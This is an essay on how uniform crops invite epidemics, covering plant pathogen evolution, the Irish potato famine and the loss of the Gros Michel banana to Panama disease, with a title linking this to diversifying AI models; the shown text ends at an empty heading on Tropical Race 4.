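# Crop epidemics, cultivar mixtures and the case for diversifying AI models

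## How plant diseases exploit uniform crops

Crop uniformity means planting large areas with plants that are alike, either in nearly all their genes or in the few that matter for disease. In *Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice*, Wolfe (2024) writes that monoculture has predominated in industrialised countries for only about the last hundred years, because uniform crops are simpler to plant and harvest by machine and yield a product of even quality. Uniformity also makes crops more vulnerable to disease, since a pathogen (a fungus, bacterium, virus or similar organism that causes disease) that can infect one plant in a uniform field can usually infect the rest.

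The standard warnings about uniform crops are the potato blight that struck Ireland in the 1840s, the loss of the Gros Michel banana to Panama disease, and the southern corn leaf blight of 1970 in the United States. The standard evidence for mixing varieties as a remedy is a trial in Yunnan, China, in which mixed rice varieties suffered far less from blast, a fungal disease. The corn epidemic prompted the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to publish a report on the danger in 1972. The council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) defines a crop as "genetically vulnerable" when its genetic constitution makes it uniformly susceptible to a pest, pathogen or environmental hazard. Plants can all be susceptible to a disease even if they are otherwise quite different, and very similar plants can all resist it.

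### Cultivars, clones and hybrids

A cultivar is a cultivated variety of a crop, which growers keep consistent from one generation to the next by controlled seed production or by cloning. How uniform it is depends on how the crop reproduces. Wheat pollinates itself, so a breeder can pick one plant whose two copies of nearly every gene already match, and its descendants will be nearly identical. Growers multiply potatoes, bananas, apples and sugar cane from tubers, shoots or cuttings, and plants grown from pieces of one plant form a clone. Corn naturally cross-pollinates, and an old-fashioned cornfield is genetically varied, but a modern corn hybrid is the offspring of two inbred lines. Each hybrid plant carries two different copies of many genes, but its neighbour carries the same two, so a field of a single-cross hybrid is about as uniform as a clone. Landraces, the older local populations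 that farmers selected and resowed themselves, are much more mixed.

By the time of the corn epidemic, a few cultivars dominated most American crops. In 1969, according to figures reprinted by the National Research Council, two varieties covered 96 percent of the pea area, four covered 72 percent of the potato area, and one covered 69 percent of the sweet potato area. Wheat was the most varied of the major grains, but nine of its 269 varieties covered half the land planted with it.

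Crop uniformity reflects a trade-off rather than carelessness. In *Using dynamic diversity to achieve durable disease resistance in agricultural ecosystems*, McDonald (2014) explains that the uniformity that makes food production efficient also speeds the evolution of pathogens. The benefits he lists are low food prices and a farming population of only 2 percent in the United States, even though the country still exports grain.

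### Three meanings of monoculture

Wolfe distinguishes three kinds of monoculture. Species monoculture is the growing of one crop, such as wheat, over large areas, often year after year. Variety monoculture is the dominance of one cultivar within that crop. Resistance monoculture is the use of the same resistance gene in many cultivars. It is harder to see because the cultivars may differ in height, yield and pedigree, but a pathogen that can overcome the shared gene can infect all of them.

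Farmers can grow many varieties of a crop and still have little genetic diversity in their fields. In the 1980s East Germany had its farmers sow mixtures of barley varieties nationwide to hold down powdery mildew, a fungal disease of the leaves. Wolfe and his colleagues found that many of those varieties contained the same resistance genes, so resistance was far less diverse than the number of varieties suggested. American breeders had a similar argument about their own crops. Duvick examined seed-industry data in 1981 and concluded that diversity had grown since 1969, but Smith objected that more varieties need not mean more diversity, because many of them share ancestors. Counting varieties is not enough to measure a crop's genetic diversity, and data on shared genes are scarce for most crops.

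Cultivars may share a weakness to disease. In 1970, many corn hybrids shared an inherited trait that breeders had adopted to make seed production easier, and that trait also made the plants susceptible to leaf blight. A shared weakness doesn't have to come from breeding. The American chestnut was a genetically varied species, yet chestnut blight, a fungus from abroad, virtually destroyed it. Both are cases of "shared susceptibility", a weakness common to plants that may otherwise differ. The National Research Council considers the chestnut an unusual case and says the problem is more often reliance on one resistance gene across large areas and successive seasons.

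### What an epidemic needs

Francl (2001) describes the "disease triangle" as the interaction of a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and an environment that favours disease. If any one is missing, there is no disease, so susceptible plants alone cannot cause an epidemic. An epidemic is the build-up of disease in a plant population over time and across space. Weather often makes the difference between a bad year and an ordinary one. In 1970 an unusually warm, wet spring favoured the corn fungus, according to AgWeb's *Plants, Not People, May Fall Prey To The Next Global Pandemic*. In a dry year the same corn would have been just as susceptible, but its susceptibility might have gone unnoticed.

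A virulent pathogen can appear in a crop in two main ways. One is by arriving from abroad. Crops carried to a new continent often leave their diseases behind, which helped some of the great plantation industries grow. Bananas in Latin America escaped Sigatoka, a leaf disease, until 1932, and rubber in Africa and Southeast Asia was still free of the leaf blight of its Amazonian homeland in 1993, according to the National Research Council. But where a pathogen is absent, breeders cannot see which of their plants would resist it, so hardly any may be resistant when it arrives. Late blight came to Ireland in this way.

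An epidemic can also start when a local pathogen population that the crop used to resist evolves to overcome that resistance. In this case, uniformity helps to produce the new pathogen as well as giving the disease room to spread.

### Fast diseases and slow ones

Late blight of potato, southern corn leaf blight and rice blast are polycyclic diseases, meaning that they complete many cycles of infection in one growing season. A spore infects a leaf and produces a lesion, which releases new spores that wind or rain carries to other leaves. If each lesion gave rise to ten others, for example, one lesion would have a million descendants after six cycles, provided that healthy leaves did not run out first. Distance gives little protection, since the airborne spore cases of late blight can travel many kilometres, as Ristaino and Pfister (2016) note in *What a Painfully Interesting Subject*. Because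 infections compound, even a modest cut in the number of new infections per cycle makes a large difference by harvest, and cultivar mixtures depend on this effect.

Fusarium wilts, such as Panama disease of banana, spread more slowly than late blight. The fungus lives in the soil and enters through the roots. It may well pass from plant to plant more than once, but mostly to near neighbours, so an outbreak can take years to cover ground that late blight would cover in weeks. According to the National Research Council, a soil-borne fungus that does not travel in seed may develop a new form in one field and stay there for decades. People can spread the fungus faster and farther by moving infected soil or planting material.

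The two ways of life also affect how readily a pathogen evolves. McDonald and Linde (2002), in *Pathogen Population Genetics, Evolutionary Potential, and Durable Resistance*, scored plant diseases on how far the pathogen's genes travel, how it reproduces, how large its populations are and how often it mutates. Panama disease scored 4, at the bottom of the scale, while rice blast scored 9 and modern populations of late blight 9 to 10. The scores are a rough guide at best. When McDonald and Linde compared them with the recorded failures of resistance in 34 diseases, mutation and gene movement together gave a correlation of only 0.35, and higher scores for reproduction were weakly correlated with slower failure, the opposite of what the scheme predicts.

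A pathogen that evolves slowly can still do serious damage. The banana trade lost its main cultivar to the disease at the bottom of the scale. If a crop has no resistance to begin with, a pathogen does not have to evolve to attack it, and even a slow one can spread through the crop given enough time.

### Races and the boom-and-bust cycle

Pathogen evolution matters most where breeders have given a crop a resistance gene. Many such genes protect against only some forms of a pathogen. These forms, called races, are defined by which cultivars they can infect. Pathologists identify a race by inoculating a standard set of plants with known resistance genes and recording which ones fall ill.

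In McDonald and Linde's account, the pathogen produces a molecule called an elicitor, and the resistance gene gives the plant a receptor that detects it. Detection triggers a defence that often kills the infected cell and stops the pathogen there. If a mutation alters the elicitor, or the pathogen stops making it, the plant fails to detect the pathogen and the infection proceeds. Such mutations are rare, but pathogen populations are large. At a rate of one in 100,000, a population of a million contains about ten mutants and a population of 100 million about a thousand.

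Those mutants may have no great advantage in a mixed stand of plants, but on a large area of one resistant cultivar they face no competition from races that cannot infect it. The result is a boom-and-bust cycle. During the boom, a new resistance gene works well, so breeders put it into more cultivars and farmers plant more of them. Wider planting increases the advantage of any mutant that can infect these cultivars, and the bust comes when its descendants multiply until they make up most of the pathogen population. People then say the resistance has broken down, although the plant has not changed and still resists the old races.

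The time a cultivar stays resistant varies widely. Stam and McDonald (2018), in *When resistance gene pyramids are not durable*, put the typical life of a resistant cultivar at a few years. A bacterial disease of tomatoes and peppers has often overcome new resistance genes within a single season. In barley, however, mlo resistance to powdery mildew has lasted for many years even though the fungus evolves fast, which suggests that some genes are harder to overcome than others.

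Plants also have quantitative resistance, which comes from many genes of small effect and seldom gives complete protection. It works about equally well against all races of a pathogen, and it weakens gradually instead of failing suddenly. In McDonald and Linde's model of this process, each of up to ten gene copies in the pathogen adds 5 percent to the infected area of a leaf. Selection slowly raises the average infected area, but the strains differ so much that an observer would hardly notice the change from one year to the next.

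The gene Yr15, which breeders transferred to wheat from a wild relative, gave nearly complete protection against yellow rust, a wind-borne fungus, for over three decades. Early in 2025 the disease appeared in north-east England on wheat varieties with high resistance ratings. *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* (2025) reports that three fungal samples, taken from three such varieties, could all infect plants carrying Yr15. Gene sequences from two of the samples indicated that the new race had probably evolved from a lineage already present in Britain. Niab, the crop research organisation that runs the national survey of cereal diseases, later found the same ability in about three-quarters of the 24 samples it tested in detail.

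The failure of one gene left many cultivars vulnerable. According to the John Innes Centre's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat*, the vulnerable varieties covered more than half of the country's wheat area and included the three best-selling varieties. Dividing a farm among those three would have done very little to spread the risk. But about half of the varieties on the national recommended list kept their resistance rating or lost no more than one point, according to *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* from AHDB, the farmers' levy board that publishes the list. Old landraces may also provide replacement genes. Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* reports trials in which 32 of 33 landrace lines already known to resist earlier strains also resisted the new race.

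The wheat case closely fits the usual moral about uniformity, which the plant pathologist Arnold Ullstrup stated in a 1972 review after the corn epidemic. AgWeb quotes him as writing that a major crop should never again be "molded into such uniformity that it is so universally vulnerable". But a bad epidemic in a uniform crop does not show that uniformity was to blame, since a more varied crop might have shared the same weakness. Variety would have saved a harvest only if some of the plants available to growers resisted the pathogen. When late blight reached England in 1845, Charles Darwin's cousin William Darwin Fox was growing potatoes descended from wild plants that Darwin had found in Chile. Ristaino and Pfister quote Fox's report that these potatoes fared no better than his other kinds. The two questions about each famous epidemic are therefore whether uniformity caused it and whether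 diversity would have helped.

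## The Irish potato blight of 1845 to 1849

Late blight was new to Europe in the 1840s, although the Spanish had brought the potato from South America some three centuries earlier. The disease is caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, a threadlike microbe. Older accounts call it a fungus, but biologists now place it in a separate group, the oomycetes. Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, date the first outbreaks to 1843, in the United States. The pathogen's earlier origin is unsettled. A common view places it in the Toluca Valley of Mexico, where the pathogen infects wild relatives of the potato, but Saville and colleagues found that the nineteenth-century lineage grouped with the oldest specimens from Colombia and Central America.

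People in Europe first noticed the disease in June 1845 near Courtrai in Belgium. According to Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, it spread over the next few weeks through the Netherlands, parts of northern France and the nearest stretch of the English coast. It appeared in eastern Ireland after the middle of August and reached the rest of the island after the middle of September. The historian Peter Gray, in *Was the Great Irish Famine a Colonial Famine?*, attributes its arrival in Ireland to the international trade in seed potatoes (tubers sold for planting), by way of Belgium and England.

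*Irish History Since 1850*, a teaching site, describes black spots and white mould on the leaves, followed by tubers rotting to a pulp. A plant that has lost its leaves cannot fill its tubers, so blight reduces the harvest even where the tubers do not rot. The speed of the attack shocked witnesses. *Meet the Lumper* (Zuckerman, 2013) quotes the English writer E.C. Large, who said that blight struck down the growing plants "like frost in summer".

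The blight destroyed about a third of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846, according to the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda in *Ireland's Great Famine*. Growers save part of each potato harvest to plant the next, so a poor harvest can reduce the next one too. According to *Agricultural Biology of the Famine*, Irish farmers took the first failure for a fluke and planted as many potatoes in 1846 as in 1845, including many they would normally have eaten. The 1846 harvest yielded barely enough tubers for the next year's planting, if that. There was little blight in 1847, but it returned in 1848 and ruined most of the crop. Gray counts 1849 as the fifth harvest in a row that the disease damaged, directly or indirectly.

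### The Lumper and the people who ate it

Growers propagate potatoes from tubers, so all the plants of a cultivar are clones of one another. The cultivar most closely linked with the famine is the Lumper, which came to Ireland from Scotland in the first years of the nineteenth century. Ó Gráda explains in *The Lumper Potato and the Famine* that it spread because it yielded heavily, tolerated poor soil and seldom failed. It was also watery and bland. Tests in the 1830s imply that it was about 21 percent dry matter, against 24 percent for the Cup and 28 percent for the Apple, two varieties the poor preferred.

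How far the Lumper dominated is uncertain. According to the Irish Times' *Famine Lumpers on the menu and in shops*, 80 percent of the population ate it in the early 1840s. The gardening site Webgrower cites a more cautious estimate by Ó Gráda, that the Lumper and the Cup together made up most of the crop on the eve of the famine. In his essay on the Lumper, Ó Gráda accepts that it had spread widely but rejects the common belief that the Irish grew almost nothing else. He finds that it was much more common in the west than in the east, but his evidence for this is thin. Of more than 1,500 witnesses to an official inquiry into poverty in 1835 and 1836, 21 complained specifically about the quality of the potatoes in their area, and nine of those came from the western counties of Galway and Mayo.

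Dependence on the potato itself is much better documented. About three million people, the poorest third or so of the population, ate almost nothing else, and a grown man among them ate four to five kilograms a day for most of the year. These "potato people" were healthier than the poor in much of Europe, since potatoes are nutritious and turf for cooking and heating was plentiful. But when the potato failed, as Ó Gráda points out, they had no cheaper food to turn to.

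### A single lineage of the pathogen

The pathogen was far more uniform than the potatoes. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* (Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues, eLife, 2013) compared the genomes of 11 strains from dried potato and tomato leaves, which botanists collected in Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896, with those of 15 modern strains. Some of the leaves were from Ireland in 1846 and 1847.

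All the historical strains belonged to one lineage, which Yoshida and colleagues named HERB-1. They examined the pathogen's mitochondrial DNA, a small genome outside the cell nucleus, and found that any two historical samples differed by an average of 0.2 letters, compared with 3.9 for modern strains of the same broad type. HERB-1 was therefore a clone, and it persisted for at least 50 years. It was closely related to US-1, the lineage that dominated the world's potato fields until the late 1970s, but was not its ancestor, as some pathologists had supposed. Yoshida and colleagues did not find HERB-1 in any modern strain. Saville and colleagues used different genetic markers and also found that one genotype caused the outbreaks on both sides of the Atlantic.

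If one clone could infect potatoes in Ireland, England, Germany and North America for half a century, many cultivars in each of those places must have been susceptible to it. The collection cannot show whether some cultivars escaped infection, because botanists who wanted specimens of blight picked diseased leaves and would have passed over resistant plants.

### Would more varieties have saved the crop?

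The famine is a standard classroom example of the danger of monoculture. *Agricultural Biology of the Famine* says the whole Irish crop was susceptible because it lacked genetic variation, and Evosite's *Monoculture and the Irish Potato Famine* lists the episode among "cases of missing genetic variation". On this view, a more varied crop would have included potatoes that survived.

Ireland had other potatoes besides the Lumper. When the Irish Folklore Commission asked in 1945 and 1946 what people remembered of the famine, people named Thistlewhippers, Pink Eyes, Weavers, Leathers, Millers' Thumbs, Derry Bucks and many others. In 1834 the English radical William Cobbett heard in Waterford that labourers who dug better kinds, Minions or Apple potatoes, for their employer had to go to another field to dig Lumpers for their own dinner.

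However, a list of names exaggerates the diversity. Ó Gráda warns that one potato may have had different names in different counties, and that some names people recalled a century later belonged to potatoes introduced after the famine. Official records could also be misleading. The Irish Garden Plant Society's *A Heritage of Beauty 6 Potatoes* (2019) reports that the Department of Agriculture's journal announced a new variety called Black Skerry at the start of the twentieth century. According to a later historian of potato varieties, it was Skerry Blue under a new name.

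Even potatoes that really were different did not necessarily respond differently to blight. A crop of 20 unrelated cultivars with different colours, flavours and harvest dates would still have been a monoculture with respect to blight if none of them could stop *Phytophthora infestans*. Ó Gráda reports that all the other varieties commonly sown in Ireland at the time succumbed along with the Lumper. The potatoes that William Darwin Fox grew in England from Chilean stock did no better than his other kinds.

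Genetic evidence supports this. Resistant plants detect a pathogen by molecules called elicitors. Yoshida and colleagues examined HERB-1's elicitor genes and found intact versions of those that four potato resistance genes, R1, R2, R3a and R4, can recognise, so a potato with any of those four genes should have resisted it. But the resistance genes came from *Solanum demissum*, a wild Mexican species, and breeders only began crossing them into the crop in the early twentieth century. The researchers searched the potato DNA in the old leaves for R3a and found related genes but not R3a itself. They assumed, but did not test, that nineteenth-century cultivars in Europe and North America were fully susceptible, and inferred from this that the cultivars lacked effective resistance genes.

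Teagasc (2020), Ireland's state agricultural research body, suggests that the choice of cultivar did make a difference. It describes the Lumper as "especially susceptible" and says that this led to the complete destruction of the crop. This is compatible with Ó Gráda's account if the other varieties also fell ill but more slowly. By the end of the century the leading potato in Ireland was the Champion, a Scottish variety with partial (quantitative) resistance to blight. If potatoes like it had been common in 1845, they might have saved part of the harvest, since a slower epidemic leaves the tubers more time to grow. But no source identifies such a potato in Irish fields at the time, and the new varieties that followed the famine gave only some respite. Ó Gráda dates the first reliable defence to the 1890s, when, by most accounts, growers adopted copper-based fungicide sprays.

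More breeding before 1845 would probably not have helped much. Farmers, botanists and gardeners were already raising new potatoes from true seed, which forms in the plant's berries and mixes the genes of two parents. They chose among the seedlings for yield and taste. They could not have selected for blight resistance in a country without blight, and crossing two potatoes does not produce a resistance gene that neither carries.

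Top Crop Manager's *The Lumper* quotes a Canadian researcher who contrasts Ireland with South America, where people grew hundreds of cultivars and could rely on others if one failed. A reader's comment on the Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog disputes this kind of argument, noting that blight is widespread in the Andes, where most of the potato's variation is found. The comment adds that if the disease evolved on wild plants in Mexico, no cultivated potato had a history of adapting to it. The comment is unsigned and carries little authority, but it fits what Yoshida and colleagues found about the source of the resistance genes. The useful diversity was in a wild Mexican plant that no European farmer grew. Even those genes would probably have protected crops only for a limited time, because when breeders put *demissum* genes into new potatoes in the 1950s and 1960s, the pathogen soon overcame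 them.

### The same disease in other countries

The Lumper is notorious for failing in Ireland, but the potato crop failed across much of northern Europe. Vanhaute and colleagues assembled estimates of the losses from a dozen regional studies, but they warn that national figures for the period are scarce and only roughly comparable.

| | Potatoes eaten per person per day | Fall in yield, 1845 | Fall in yield, 1846 | Effect on deaths |
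|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | about 1 million excess deaths |
| Scottish Highlands | high | no estimate | about 80% | limited rise, late 1846 to early 1847 |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 40,000–50,000 excess deaths, 1846–1848 |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | deaths up 32% in 1847 |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no estimate | 47% | about 42,000 excess deaths |

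In 1845 Belgium and the Netherlands lost a far larger share of their potatoes than Ireland did. The varieties grown in Belgium did not withstand the blight either, which counts against the idea that the Lumper, or Ireland's reliance on it, explains why the crop failed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because the weather differed and the disease reached Belgium in June but most of Ireland only in September, when much of the crop had already grown.

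Countries rank differently by deaths than by crop losses. Ireland lost about one-eighth of its people to hunger and the diseases that came with it, and in 1847 its death rate was more than three times the normal level. The rest of Europe had a few hundred thousand deaths at most, and the blight was not the only cause of many of them. In 1846 the rye harvest fell by about half in Belgium and nearly as much in the Netherlands and Prussia, where bread mattered more than potatoes to most people. In 1845 the Belgian potato crop had failed almost completely, but the country had other food, and people suffered hardship without mass death.

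Potatoes covered about a third of Ireland's arable land, and the country exported grain and meat to England, but its poorest people lived on potatoes. They sold their labour, or the other crops they raised, to pay the rent. Growing several potato cultivars would have left them just as exposed, but oats or barley they could afford to eat would have helped, because blight does not attack cereals. Ó Gráda concludes that the famine would have been less lethal if people had depended less on the potato.

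The Scottish Highlands are the closest comparison. The people there ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish, lost about four-fifths of the crop in 1846 and had the same government in London, yet few of them starved. Vanhaute and colleagues summarise the historian T.M. Devine's explanation. Fewer people were at risk, they relied less on a single crop, and they could find temporary work in the industrial Lowlands. Landlords and the Free Church of Scotland also gave relief quickly. Many Highland landlords had money from sheep farming, while Irish landlords were often absent and short of funds, and some evicted tenants in large numbers.

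Flanders also had many poor smallholders who relied heavily on potatoes. Vanhaute's *So worthy an example to Ireland* describes an economy of small household farms combined with a large rural flax industry. The flax trade was in crisis in the 1840s, and the linen districts had the highest death rates in Belgium. But village institutions were strong, and in the worst-hit areas about two-fifths of the people received communal aid.

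### The dispute over British policy

Almost all historians agree that the blight set off the famine, but they disagree about how many of the deaths a different government could have prevented. The nationalist writer John Mitchel wrote in 1860 that "The Almighty, indeed, sent the potato blight, but the English created the famine." He argued that Ireland produced more than enough other food to feed itself and that Britain forced the export of that food in order to let people die.

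The economic historian Peter Solar undermined the first part of Mitchel's case. According to Gray, Solar examined the trade figures and the calories in each foodstuff and found a real shortage of food, at least from 1845 to 1847. Stopping exports would not have replaced the lost potatoes. Gray adds that keeping more grain in the country might still have saved many lives in the winter of 1846 to 1847, if the government had also found a way to get it to people with no money.

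Belgium banned food exports in September 1845 and bought grain abroad, so that its imports of bread grain doubled and then trebled. The Netherlands kept its borders largely open. Deaths in 1847 still rose by similar amounts, about 30 percent in Belgium and 32 percent in the Netherlands. A malaria epidemic on the Dutch coast inflated the Dutch figure, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of Belgium's policy. Neither country depended on the potato nearly as much as Ireland did, so these figures cannot be used to determine what an export ban would have achieved there.

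The record of relief is more damaging to the British government. Relief began with public works, which employed 700,000 people at their height in the spring of 1847. They paid too little, often missed the neediest, and made hungry people work outdoors in winter. Soup kitchens replaced them and fed three million people a day at their peak, which shows that the state could feed people on that scale. But when food prices fell that summer, the government treated the famine as a local problem and left it to the workhouses and Irish taxpayers. Anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the land to qualify for relief. About a quarter of all excess deaths were in workhouses.

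Historians explain these choices differently. David Nally sees a colonial project to remake Irish society, and Christine Kinealy supports much of that case. Robin Haines defends Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official most often blamed for the policy, while Charles Read argues that a crisis in the London money markets left the government with little room to act. Joel Mokyr stresses the weakness of the Irish economy before 1845, but he and Ó Gráda count the failure of the state as a serious cause of the deaths. Gray judges that the government was weak and divided, and that it did not intend genocide but put British interests ahead of Irish lives. Ó Gráda acknowledges the extraordinary scale of the disaster but holds that the government's determination to save money, and to make the Irish pay for the crisis, must have raised the death toll.

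Blight caused serious potato failures in Ireland again in the early 1860s and the late 1870s, before growers had a reliable defence against it. The west suffered hardship both times, but deaths did not rise significantly. By then death and emigration had removed much of the population that had lived on potatoes alone, and the survivors were less poor.

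## The Gros Michel banana and Panama disease

Panama disease, or fusarium wilt, struck a crop far more uniform than Ireland's potatoes. From the late nineteenth century until about 1960, the companies that exported bananas from the Caribbean and Central America relied almost entirely on one clone, Gros Michel. They lost plantations to the disease for some 70 years and knew of resistant bananas for most of that time, whereas the Irish had almost no warning and, as far as anyone knows, no resistant potato to plant.

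### Why exporters grew a single clone

Export bananas have to survive a long journey without ripening too soon. In the early nineteenth century, sailing ships from the Caribbean often reached the United States with their whole load spoiled. Steamships and railways made the trade dependable, and by 1905 bananas had gone from a luxury to a cheap fruit, according to the plant pathologist Ploetz (2005) in *Panama Disease*.

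Gros Michel suited this trade well. It bore huge bunches of large, well-flavoured fruit that resisted bruising, so workers could load the bunches onto trains and ships without packing them. Shopkeepers cut the fruit from the stem as they sold it. American wholesalers learned how to ripen this one banana, and their customers came to expect its appearance. The United Fruit Company, founded in 1899, dominated the trade and timed its harvests to meet its ships, which was easier when every bunch ripened at about the same rate.

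Gros Michel fruit develops without pollination and contains practically no seed, so growers multiply the plant from suckers, the shoots that sprout from its underground stem. For a crop to evolve resistance, some plants must inherit more of it than others and leave more offspring. Gros Michel plants were clones and hardly differed, so selection had almost no variation to act on. In the early 1920s United Fruit's researchers collected plants that had survived on diseased plantations and exposed them to the fungus. These soon fell ill too, so they had evidently survived through luck rather than resistance.

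Gros Michel is not completely sterile. Breeders have crossed it with other bananas, and any clone picks up occasional mutations as growers copy it. But nobody raised seedlings on the plantations, and useful mutations were too rare to save the crop. The fungus has no known sexual stage, yet it is much more varied than Gros Michel. The second part of Ploetz's *Panama Disease* (2005) counts more than 20 groups of strains.

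### How the fungus spreads

ProMusa's *Fusarium wilt of banana*, a reference page from a banana research network, describes how the soil fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense* enters through the small feeder roots and grows into the vessels that carry water up the plant. The fungus blocks these vessels, and the plant wilts. The oldest leaves turn yellow and collapse, the base of the stem often splits, and the plant eventually dies. The strains that cause the disease in Gros Michel are classed as race 1.

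An infected sucker looks healthy until it is about four months old, so growers who dug suckers on one plantation to start another could spread the disease. Bancroft, who described the disease in Australia in 1876, noticed this and advised growers to inspect the inside of suckers before planting. The fungus also spreads in running water and in soil on boots, tools and vehicles.

Spores of the fungus that causes Panama disease can survive in the ground for more than 30 years, according to Teleamazonas' *Alerta por hongo Fusarium en Ecuador* (2026). Fungicides do not control the fungus, and fumigants cannot clear it from the soil. If a company replanted a lost plantation with Gros Michel, the new plants would catch the disease from the ground.

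### Losses and their cost

The disease probably originated in Southeast Asia but was first recorded near Brisbane in 1874. ProMusa dates the first report from Panama to 1890. Costa Rica had the disease within a decade, followed by Suriname in 1906, Cuba in 1908, Trinidad in 1909, Jamaica in 1911, Honduras in 1916 and Guatemala in 1919. United Fruit had spread its plantations over several countries so that a storm, a flood or a hostile government could not stop all its production at once. This gave little protection against Panama disease, because the company grew the same clone everywhere and its workers, tools and planting material moved between sites.

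By 1910 growers had abandoned about 8,000 hectares each in Costa Rica and Panama. Ploetz lists later losses of 30,000 hectares in Honduras's Ulúa Valley between 1940 and 1960, 6,000 hectares around Quepos in Costa Rica and 4,000 in Suriname. ProMusa puts the total area abandoned at more than 40,000 hectares, but it was probably much larger, because Ploetz's three cases alone add up to 40,000.

The usual estimate of the cost is 2.3 billion dollars. *Going Bananas?*, a public information page about the disease, gives this as the damage from an epidemic "in the 1950s" and does not explain where the figure comes from. Ploetz added up recorded losses up to 1960, allowed for the high cost of establishing a plantation, and arrived at about 400 million dollars. He then converted this to "at least $2.3 billion" in the money of 2000. The conversion multiplies the sum by 5.75, close to the rise in American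 consumer prices between 1960 and 2000, so he seems to have treated all the losses as if they had occurred in 1960. That would understate the earlier ones. The estimate is a rough minimum for several decades of damage to plantations, and it leaves out unemployment, lost income and abandoned villages.

### Why the companies cleared new land

For decades, banana companies found it cheaper to move to new land than to switch to another variety. Governments granted them large areas of rainforest, and newly cleared soil produced good harvests without fertiliser. When a plantation failed, the company abandoned it and cleared land for another. Exports kept growing even as the disease cut the working life of a typical plantation from 15–20 years to less than five.

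Researchers had identified resistant bananas as early as 1910, according to ProMusa. In the 1920s United Fruit tested more than 150 kinds from Africa, Asia and the Pacific at a secret island nursery. Two of the best, Valery and Lacatan, belonged to the Cavendish group, a set of closely related clones. They yielded well, tasted good and resisted the disease, but they bruised easily. The researchers reported that they would have to be shipped in boxes and could never be profitable, and the company shelved the project. American orchards were already shipping apples in boxes without excessive expense, so their cost was probably not the main obstacle. Managers were more afraid that wholesalers and shoppers would reject a banana that looked and ripened differently.

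Breeding a resistant version of Gros Michel proved difficult. In 1928 the first banana-breeding programme, in Trinidad, released a hybrid called I.C.2 as a resistant replacement, but it later succumbed to Panama disease in Honduras. Ploetz attributes the failure to testing that did not account for differences between strains of the fungus.

United Fruit also hoped to save Gros Michel by farming it better. Its scientists long believed that the disease took hold mainly in poor or exhausted soil, so the company spent heavily on drainage, irrigation and fertiliser. The disease soon reached most of the improved plantations, and irrigation may have helped carry it there. Between 1945 and 1955 the company flooded more than 10,000 hectares in Panama and Honduras with about a metre of water to drown the fungus. The flooding killed more of the competing microbes than of the fungus, which quickly returned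 after the land had drained.

### The change to Cavendish

By the mid-1950s, accessible land free of the disease was scarce in Central America and production costs were soaring. Ecuador had entered the market with cheap Gros Michel. ProMusa considers this competition the reason growers changed cultivars, since those in Central America could compete only by replanting their infested land with a resistant banana. Ploetz puts more weight on the disease itself, which he says had made it impossible to keep growing Gros Michel. The two explanations are compatible, because the disease had raised Central American growers' costs and so made it harder for them to compete with Ecuador.

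Standard Fruit, a smaller company than United Fruit, moved to Cavendish bananas first. In the early 1950s it worked out a simple way to pack them in boxes, and in 1956 it reached an agreement with Costa Rica to reopen abandoned banana land. Managers at United Fruit called its success a flash in the pan. United Fruit's profits had fallen from 35 million dollars in 1950 to less than 5 million in 1956, partly because of strikes and storms, but the company did not follow until 1962.

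The change affected every stage of the trade after the harvest. Cableways carry bunches of Cavendish from the field to a packing station, where workers cut them into smaller clusters called hands. They float the hands in water to wash off latex, which oozes from the cuts and can stain the skin. Then they spray the fruit with fungicide, box it, stack the boxes on pallets and load them into refrigerated trucks. Ploetz notes that the fruit usually leaves port within 48 hours of harvest.

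The industry had replaced one uniform crop with another, and the replacement worked against race 1. Cavendish grew successfully for decades in the soils where Gros Michel had died. Few resistance genes in other crops have lasted as long as its resistance to race 1. Latin America and the Caribbean still supply about three-quarters of the world's banana exports. Ploetz believes that without Cavendish, dependence on Gros Michel would have been "fatal" to the trade. The export plantations therefore survived because of the diversity of bananas elsewhere in the world, although almost none of it was growing on the plantations.

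### Tropical Race 4

Cavendish soon dominated beyond the export trade as well. Botanists recognise about 1,000 banana cultivars in 50 groups, but Ploetz put the Cavendish group alone at 41 percent of world production in 2005, and more than twice as much of it was eaten locally as exported. Lee (2026), in *Banana threat*, an article for Taiwan's Central News Agency, puts its share at roughly half of production and more than 90 percent of exports.

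Pathologists knew that Cavendish could catch fusarium wilt in subtropical places such as South Africa and the Canary Islands, where cold winters weakened the plants. In the lowland tropics, Cavendish seemed safe. In the early 1990s, the disease destroyed new Cavendish plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia within a few years. The strain responsible, Tropical Race 4 (TR4), kills Cavendish in warm conditions even when the plants are under no other stress. A biographical note to Ploetz's *Gone bananas* says he first identified TR4 in 1989, and ProMusa traces the first samples to Taiwan. According to Lee, TR4 had been attacking plantations in Taiwan since 1967, though nobody could have recognised it as a separate strain at the time.

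TR4 is genetically distinct from race 1, and its appearance does not mean that race 1 evolved to overcome Cavendish. Growers had planted Cavendish on a large scale in the region where bananas, and probably the fungus, originated, and the crop was exposed to a strain it could not resist. It is less clear how the strain got into some of those plantations. Ploetz found it puzzling that outbreaks began on land with no recent history of bananas, among supposedly disease-free plantlets raised in laboratories.

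The damage in Asia was heavy. Taiwan's banana-growing area fell from about 50,000 hectares in the 1960s to about 6,000 by the early 2000s, although ProMusa does not separate the effect of the disease from other causes. A 2006 survey found about 6,700 hectares severely affected in Guangdong, China. *TR4 disease threatens banana production across global markets*, published by the trade news site FreshPlaza, reports that TR4 affected more than 15,000 hectares of Cavendish on the Philippine island of Mindanao in 2015.

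### Where TR4 is now

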